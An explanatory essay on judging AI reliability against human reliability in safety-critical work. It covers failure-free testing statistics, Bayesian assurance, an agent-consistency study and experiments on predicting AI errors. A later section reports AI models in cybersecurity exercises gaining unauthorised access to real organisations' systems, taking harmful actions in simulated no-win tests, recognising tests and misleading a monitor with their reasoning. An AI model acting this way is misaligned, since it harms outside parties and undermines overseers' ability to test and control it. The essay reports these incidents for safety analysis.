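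*Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (Homendy, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a collision near Washington that killed 67 people, describing human error in complex systems as a consequence and not a cause. Homendy also cites a train that hit a dump truck at a level crossing in Missouri in 2022. The NTSB found that the crossing's design made it hard for drivers to see trains and for heavy trucks to stop. Missouri then addressed safety at that crossing and 49 others. If investigators had only blamed the driver, the next truck would have met the same hazard, whether a person or an AI was driving it.

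Some of the survey's evidence favours automation. Among the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved a failure to notice something, often through inattention or distraction, and 7% involved a driver who had fallen asleep or was otherwise unable to act. An AI doesn't fall asleep or look at a phone, but it can make poor decisions, such as misjudging another driver's speed, which were involved in another 33% of these crashes. The survey therefore can't be used to claim that automation would prevent 94% of crashes, or any other particular share.

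### Can AI adapt too?

People, like AI models, can struggle when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar form. All four American simulator crews failed when faults they had trained for appeared in an unexpected setting. This is a reason to doubt an airline captain's claim in the ALPA article that adaptability is "a uniquely human strength".

Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested AI models on a change of this kind in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers", so a model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. The six models' accuracy fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The two models designed to reason step by step were among the least affected. Models have improved greatly since then. The researchers also didn't give the altered questions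 to doctors, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city while Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and said that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. The AI could usually manage a dark junction, but it sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had not prepared for so many dark junctions at once. The staff could not keep up with the requests, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

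The chemical company could compare its workers and its AI by giving both the same unfamiliar combinations of faults in a simulator. It would have to keep those combinations out of the training of both. But it could test only combinations that its engineers had thought of, and real failures can go beyond what engineers expect. The damage to the Qantas aircraft, for example, was worse than the aircraft's safety analysis had modelled.

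## How much testing it takes to show that an AI component rarely fails

Even if the company's engineers could think of every kind of alarm, they could test the AI on only a limited number of alarms, so a perfect score would still leave some doubt about how often it fails.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the AI has the same probability *p* of failing on each alarm, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of getting through *n* alarms without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the company needs a test so long that an AI with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

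(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When *p* is small, this works out at

*n* ≥ ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

The 95% means that an AI with a failure rate of *p* or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this particular AI's failure rate is below *p*.

To show that the AI fails less than 1 time in 1,000, the company needs to test it on about 3,000 alarms without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 alarms. Even an AI that fails only 1 time in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 alarms, and so of not passing the first test.

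For the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the same rule requires 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft considered earlier would need 1,000 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that they are safer than people would take far more driving. If their death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles. Reported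 crashes are more common than deaths, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse than people on that measure.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that RAND's fleet of 100 cars was unrealistically small, and fleets such as Waymo's are now much larger. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking what a company can show before it has permission to operate on that scale. Regulators know from records that most large airliner types have turned out to be safe, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it is one of the rare ones that will kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

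### Why testing alone can't reach the strictest targets

Two papers from 1993 argue that no testing method avoids the need for this much testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several possible ways to shorten the testing for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

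Another option is to run the tests faster than real time. This doesn't help much with flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs every second of a flight. But for a program that receives one input a month, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. The chemical plant's alarm is closer to this case, which is why the company can test thousands of alarms in an afternoon. But someone also has to work out the right response to each one, and that may take longer than running the test.

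Designers can also have three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But to confirm that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which is as hard as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

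Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program will keep working. If we know nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing, they put the chance that it will run for another *s* hours at

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. We would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of another billion.

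Littlewood and Strigini accept that software can be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in 1990, but engineers could confirm this only after many copies had been in use. One solution is to design a system that doesn't need such reliable software. If the chemical company keeps its automatic shutdown, which fails 1 time in 100, the AI can fail up to 1 time in 10 and the plant will still meet its target, as long as the AI and the shutdown fail independently. About 30 alarms without a failure would be enough to show that the AI fails no more often than that.

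### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from reviewing its design or from experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. In its usual form, it requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and hardly anyone could justify all of those probabilities. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the probabilities chosen.

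*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less prior information, such as the single statement "we are 90% confident that the AI fails no more than 1 time in 10,000". Many probability distributions fit that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose the chemical company makes that statement and wants to show that the AI fails less than 1 time in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability is that the AI fails just over 1 time in 1,000, because a much worse AI would soon fail a test and be easier to tell from a good one. The odds that the AI is good enough start at 9 to 1. A good AI passes each test with probability 0.9999 and the bad one with probability 0.999, so each success multiplies the odds by about 1.0009. After 830 successes,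 the odds are 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the AI fails no more than 1 time in 10,000 | Failure-free alarms needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The simple rule gave about 3,000, so prior evidence saves a lot of testing only when it is strong. Zhao and colleagues' results for driverless cars show the same pattern. If assessors are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars are at least as safe as people, compared with RAND's 275 million. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

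A single death greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose assessors start out 90% confident that a car meets its design goal, and want to show that its death rate is below about 0.4 per 100 million miles. They need about 190 million miles of driving if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion if one person does. In the most pessimistic case, a car that met its design goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car missed it.

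The 90% prior confidence needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of this support could come from a simple backup that doesn't use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Such support is harder to find for the learned parts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that simple protection software may be free of faults, but that we can't expect this of the software that drives a car. Prior confidence also depends partly on judgement, and experts may disagree about it as widely as the human reliability analysts did.

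Companies already combine different kinds of evidence, though less formally. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving, found that they weigh test results, benchmarks and engineering judgement when deciding whether to release a system, with no universal threshold.

### Assumptions that learned models strain

Both the simple rule and the Bayesian method assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the AI never fails when the plant's sensors agree but fails 1 time in 10 when they disagree. If the sensors disagree in only 1 test in 1,000, the AI has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If they disagree in 1 in 20 real alarms, the AI will fail in 1 in 200, five times as often as the company thinks it has shown.

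Conventional software can have the same problem. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) recounts that the Ariane 4 rocket had 113 successful launches and three failures. Engineers reused some of its software in Ariane 5, whose different flight path produced a number too large for the program to handle. The first Ariane 5 was destroyed less than a minute after lift-off in 1996. An engineer can look for the line of conventional code that sets such a limit, but a learned model may have no such line, so it is harder to tell which differences between the tests and real use matter.

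The tests must also be independent. If the engineers make 3,000 alarms by slightly altering 30 recorded incidents, the AI may respond the same way to every version of an incident. In the worst case, the company has only 30 independent tests, and can claim only that the AI fails less than about 1 time in 10. Similarly, 100 camera images of one pedestrian are not 100 independent tests of whether a car can recognise pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is "only approximate, at best" for a driving system's successive decisions.

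Salako and Muhammad also show that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when they try to be cautious, if their records don't separate false alarms from missed dangers. Some mistakes are hard to classify. If the AI opens the cooling valve and the vessel doesn't burst, the engineers can't observe what would have happened with the valve shut, so they have to reconstruct it with a model of the plant.

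### How much old evidence counts after an update

The calculations so far also assume that the AI stays the same, but developers often retrain a model to correct its mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much extra driving a new version needs after the old one has covered 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors are certain the new version is no worse, it needs none. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessors had 90% confidence in the old version's design but are only 80% sure that the new one is no worse.

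*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors often either keep all the old evidence or discard it all, and offers a way to count part of it. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replaces about 120 summer ones. The car's software doesn't change in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

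Repeating every test after an update can be slow. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) considers five updates to two driver-assistance functions. Owners could install these updates in 11 new combinations. Running all 224 tests takes 59 hours of simulation, so testing every combination would take 649 hours, or 27 days. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls for methods that identify which claims an update affects, so that engineers can retest only those. Identifying them is difficult when retraining can change a model's response to almost any input.

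The chemical company can test each version on another 3,000 alarms, but they need to be new. If the engineers trained the AI on the alarms it had got wrong, passing those alarms would show little about how it handles others.

### What simulation and proof can add

Engineers can run far more tests in simulation than in the real world. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, roughly 500 times as many as its cars had driven on public roads. But simulated tests only show how the AI behaves in the simulator. If the simulated sensors never drift slowly out of calibration, engineers can't learn how the AI responds to that drift, even from a million simulated alarms. They can compare results from simulation and reality for some situations, but rare and dangerous situations are the hardest to reproduce.

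*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof covers, so it can rule out failures too rare for testing to find. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time. They also pointed out that a proof can contain mistakes and applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

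Researchers have since produced such proofs for software in real use. In 2009, an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write proofs of this kind too, and a separate program checks every step, so engineers don't have to trust the model. A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

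The chemical company could use this kind of proof to show that its control software always sends the "open" command when the AI's output calls for it. Proving that the AI always detects a runaway reaction would be much harder, because a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody can fully specify what a runaway reaction looks like in readings from faulty sensors, or what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Researchers can prove some things about learned models, such as that an answer will stay the same if every sensor reading changes by less than half a degree, but this doesn't show that the original answer was correct.

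The company could instead use a simple program that opens the valve whenever the temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever the AI recommends, and prove that program correct. The company would then depend less on the AI, though it would still need the sensors and valve to work.

### Has any pilot or surgeon passed such a test?

No individual pilot has shown a failure rate near one in a billion hours. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year for 30 years without an accident has 27,000 hours of evidence. By the simple rule, this shows only that the pilot's accident rate is below 1 in 9,000 hours, whereas the worldwide average in the 1970s was about 1 in 250,000. A surgeon who performs 6,000 operations without a fatal mistake has shown only that the rate of such mistakes is below 1 in 2,000. It would be unfair to reject an AI merely because it can't pass a test that no person could pass.

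We trust a new pilot largely because of what we know about earlier ones. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this kind of inference requires enough past cases to know what is typical, and the new case has to belong to the same population. Airlines have employed very many pilots, who all have human senses and similar training. New pilots differ from one another, but mostly in ways that instructors have seen before.

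There are far fewer past models to learn from. If we know only that *n* out of *n* earlier products met a target, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will too at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If a developer's last eight models all met the target, the chance that the ninth will meet it is 9 in 10. With 10,000 successful predecessors, it would be 99.99%. Even the 9 in 10 estimate assumes that someone could confirm that the earlier models met the target, and that the new model is similar enough to them. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products. If a new model has a different design or different training data, its predecessors' success may be weak evidence that it will meet the target.

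Evidence about one version of a model, however, applies to every identical copy used under the same conditions. If 10,000 cars run the same software, the fleet collects 10,000 days of evidence about that software in one day, far faster than a person could build up driving experience. But the developer has to leave that version in use long enough to collect the evidence needed, which may mean delaying an update that would correct a known fault.

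## Whether AI agents act consistently and know when they are likely to fail

Identical copies of a model don't always respond to the same case in the same way, so a company that installs one version in every plant still has to measure how consistently it responds. Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it carried out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. None of the tasks was safety-critical, but the researchers drew their list of desirable qualities from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries.

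### How the researchers tested the agents

The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a set of problems that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also handled 26 requests from simulated airline customers, such as changing a booking, in a test called τ-bench ("tau-bench"). The test originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

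The researchers planned five attempts at each task. They then repeated the tasks under altered conditions. They reworded the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, gave each use of a tool a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout, and changed date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate AI model checked the records for broken rules.

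These results feed into twelve metrics, which all run from 0 to 1:

| Quality | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task |
| | Action mix | It takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Action order | It takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Its time and cost vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | It succeeds about as often when tools fail |
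| | Environment | It succeeds about as often when data formats change |
| | Wording | It succeeds about as often when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | It reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures |
| | Brier score | Its confidence is close to 100% for successes and 0% for failures |
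| Safety | Compliance | It breaks a rule on few tasks |
| | Harm | The rules it breaks are minor ones |

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, but leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts similar metrics for finance but doesn't combine any of them. It recommends setting a minimum for each before testing starts.

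A chemical company would need a different scale for harm. On the study's scale, the worst violations count only four times as much as minor ones, whereas the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter than its limit for major ones.

### Better agents, but not much more consistent

If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

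(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04, and five successes or five failures give 1. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, according to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The conference version corrects this.

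Mixed results matter more when every attempt must succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

Princeton's website gives separate results on τ-bench for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 attempts, which fits three attempts at each of the 26 tasks and not five. The other two models' figures also fit three attempts. On that basis, we can work out how many tasks each model solved every time, sometimes or never:

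| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

The success rate almost quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Errors therefore became rarer but more erratic. About four in five of Claude 3 Haiku's failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times, compared with roughly half of GPT-5.5's, which makes GPT-5.5's remaining failures harder to design around. The numbers are small, though, and three failures can't show that a model would never solve a task. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt fails three times in a row about a third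 of the time.

Princeton reports that the success rate on GAIA rose from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. At 0.60, GPT-5.5 gave both right and wrong answers to at least 4 questions in 10. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 because it got nearly everything wrong, and consistent failure counts as much as consistent success in this metric.

Agents also varied in the order of their actions, though they tended to take similar kinds of action on each attempt at a task. Suppose the chemical plant's AI cuts the feed, opens the valve and calls the supervisor on one attempt, but opens the valve before cutting the feed on the next. The two attempts score 1 for consistency in the mix of actions, which is identical, but only 0.33 for consistency in order, because two of the three steps have to change to turn one sequence into the other. The order might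 not matter when booking a flight, but it could in a reactor.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can find more ways to solve a problem. They also note that some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed those questions every time. Consistent failure could also explain some of the smaller models' advantage, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

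### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every possible token, and the software picks one at random with a probability proportional to

exp(*z* / *T*)

*T* is a setting called the *temperature*. The closer it is to zero, the more often the software picks the highest-scoring token, and at zero it always does.

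Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but the agents' results still varied. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. The chips that run a model add up enormous numbers of values, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice, so an agent may open a different web page and end up with a different answer.

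Some of the variation came from sources other than rounding. The researchers couldn't change the temperature of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so some of these models' variation may come from random choices. GAIA's agents also used live websites, which can change between attempts, and another language model played the customers in τ-bench.

The chemical company could remove much of this variation by running the model on its own computers, with the sampling temperature set to zero and a fixed order of calculation. The AI would then respond identically to identical readings. But no two real alarms produce exactly the same readings, and a difference of a hundredth of a degree could change a close decision, just as rounding does.

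Another option is to run the model three times and act on the majority answer. This makes the AI more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only on the types of alarm the AI usually gets right. If the AI's errors are independent, voting raises accuracy from 80% to about 90% on one type of alarm, but lowers it from 20% to about 10% on another.

### Confidence that matches the average but not the case

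To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the attempts into groups by stated confidence. If group *b* contains *n* of the *N* attempts, with average confidence *c* and success rate *s*, the score is

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*s* − *c*|

where the sum runs over all the groups. Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the agent reported more confidence in the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score in the table reflects both qualities. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

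Suppose two agents each handle 100 alarms and get 80 right. Agent C reports 80% confidence every time. Agent D reports 95% confidence on 80 of the alarms and gets 76 of those right, then reports 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets 4 right. The company can send up to 20 alarms to the automatic shutdown.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination (ties count as half) | 0.5 | 0.875 |
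| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Failures after sending 20 alarms to the shutdown | about 16 | about 4 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but Agent C's confidence gives the company no help in choosing which alarms to send.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had much the same weakness as Agent C on τ-bench. Princeton gives it 0.81 for calibration but only 0.52 for discrimination. The calibration score is less impressive than it looks because the model succeeded 80.8% of the time and would have earned the same score by reporting 100% confidence on every task. An overconfident model's calibration score can therefore improve just because the model succeeds more often.

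GPT-5.5 improved more convincingly on the same tasks. Its calibration was 0.89, up from 0.73 for GPT-5.2, and its discrimination was 0.72, up from 0.57. Across all the models, calibration has improved noticeably. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench gives agents more clues about how they are doing, such as the customer's replies. An AI responding to a plant alarm might also get useful feedback, because it could watch whether the temperature falls after it opens the valve. But by then there might be little time left to hand over.

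These scores rely on the agents' own reports, since users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal calculations. A company with fuller access could train a separate program to predict an agent's failures from those calculations, and might get better warnings.

### Other results and the missing human group

Newer agents broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke no rules in 36% of tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. The most common violations were wrong refunds or charges. Most models also coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats.

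Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate to 69% of its original level, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash's to 88%. The company could avoid much of this by always giving its AI the same instructions. The robustness scores may also miss some changes, because they compare only overall success rates. If an agent failed ten tasks it had completed before the rewording, but completed ten it had failed, it would still get a perfect score.

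The Princeton researchers added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models for the final version, and found the same general trend of large gains in accuracy and small gains in reliability. The 15 models tested don't include newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they used only two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on an AI to judge violations.

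The study's most important limitation for comparing AI with people is that no human group did the same tasks, so we can't tell from its results whether AI agents are more or less consistent than people. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but that figure doesn't measure whether the same person would get the same questions right on another day. This would be hard to test, because people remember questions they have already answered. Researchers could instead give workers slightly different versions of an alarm several weeks apart, and give the AI the same versions.

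### Skilled agents that do the wrong thing

An agent can be skilled, consistent and well calibrated and still do something its owner would never allow. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that high scores on their metrics don't rule this out.

Several incidents in 2026 showed the difference between competence and conduct. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. In each of the four, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise built by an outside company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

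Anthropic first said that the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. In September, it published a fuller assessment and withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no sign of goals beyond the exercise.

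Some of the evidence came from researchers re-running the models from points in the original records with some details changed. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers made the setting look more real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the signs that the setting was real were unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

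A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most re-runs. A model's conduct, like the accuracy of its answers, can vary between attempts, so a single good decision is weak evidence of how it will behave.

Overall failure rates can also hide this kind of problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious as these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But when researchers built simulated exercises that had no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an AI playing the other characters was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the company running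 the chemical plant would want to know what its AI does when it can't both follow the rules and complete its task.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in accepting that some tasks are impossible. The two versions scored similarly on its tests of conduct, so it released the other one, which employees found more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

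### When a model suspects a test

All the testing methods so far assume that an AI behaves the same in tests as it would in service. That may not be true if the AI can tell when it is being tested. In Princeton's study, for example, some file paths contained GAIA's name, so the agent could have recognized that it was taking a well-known test. The researchers removed the name and also blocked websites where agents had looked up the answers.

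Suppose the plant's AI fails on 1 in 10,000 alarms that it classifies as drills, but on 1 in 20 that it classifies as real emergencies. If it classifies every simulated alarm as a drill, it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it passes, the company would conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms, when its failure rate in real emergencies is at least 50 times higher.

Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in the simulated exercises only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake, so they might behave better in a real one. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when it wasn't. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards that conclusion because much of their training takes place in simulations.

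Testers can't fully trust what a model writes about its situation. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

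In another incident, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model also took unauthorised actions in that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the configuration error can't be the whole explanation.

People also behave differently when someone is watching. Drivers slow down near speed cameras, and hospital staff clean their hands more often in front of an inspector. The crews in the Halden simulator knew that no reactor would melt down if they made a mistake, and the pilots on the FAA group's 9,155 flights had an observer recording their work. Human error probabilities therefore have a similar weakness. But engineers can check some of them against records of ordinary work, such as data from decades of flights. They also have a fair idea of what changes when people are observed,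 such as how much care they take. It is harder to guess which detail of a test will affect an AI's behaviour, or in which direction.

The chemical company could let its AI read the plant's live data for several months and record what it would do, without giving it control of the valve. Nothing in the readings would mark them as a test. But if the temperature runs away only once in ten years, almost all the readings will be routine, and the company will still need to simulate emergencies to find out how the AI responds to them.

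## Whether people can foresee the mistakes of AI as well as those of other people

When an AI advises a shift worker at a chemical plant, the worker has to judge whether each recommendation is sound. Workers already judge one another this way. They double-check a trainee's reading of an unusual alarm and keep an eye on a colleague who has been awake all night. They could do the same for an AI only to the extent that they can foresee its failures.

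### A moon-landing experiment

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked 119 students to predict the outcomes of simulated moon landings, some flown by a person and some by an AI. The AI was a neural network that had learned to land through trial and error.

The students first played 30 rounds themselves. They had to fire a spacecraft's engines so that it landed between two flags before time ran out, and most never managed it. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback along the way. The researchers made sure the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

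Some of the students knew who was flying and others didn't. The table gives the share of outcomes they predicted correctly:

| | AI's successes | AI's failures | Human's successes | Human's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Didn't know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Anyone who guessed "success" every time, without watching the recordings, would have been right on 60% of the landings. Students who knew that the AI was flying were right on about 59% of its landings overall. They were right on about 68% of the human operator's landings.

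However, a supervisor who always expects success never steps in. If these students had taken over whenever they expected a failure, they would have done so in 54% of the landings the AI went on to fail and 38% of those it went on to complete. With the human operator, the figures would have been 66% and 30%. The students could tell the AI's bad landings from its good ones to some extent, but the difference was only 16 percentage points, compared with 36 for the human.

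The AI tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground towards the centre, whereas people usually tried to steady the craft above the landing area first. Students who didn't know whether a person or the AI was flying also found the AI harder to predict, so the difficulty is more likely to come from its flying style than from prejudice about AI.

The students didn't notice the difference. When asked how many outcomes they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for the AI as for the human. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. A company therefore can't assume that its most skilled workers will be the best at spotting an AI's mistakes, or will realise when they miss one.

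The experiment has clear limits. The participants were students playing an unfamiliar game, and the AI was a small model from 2022 that only played that game. The participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how the AI behaved. Someone who had watched it slide in from the side a hundred times might know which slides end badly. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current AI model. Kandul and colleagues also point out that AI often outperforms people in real applications, and that a company would have to weigh this advantage against the loss of predictability.

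### Judging an AI as if it were a person

Workers can foresee one another's mistakes partly by imagining themselves in the same position, as analysts do when they estimate human error. A worker who finds an alarm confusing expects a colleague to find it confusing too. Workers also expect one another to make more mistakes on hard tasks than on easy ones.

People tend to judge AI as they judge other people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what AI models would choose in problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the models'. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. That expectation can be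 badly wrong, since *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a language model's accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks that used the same dataset.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one AI answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 types of task. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. When expectations did change, a small language model could learn to predict the changes.

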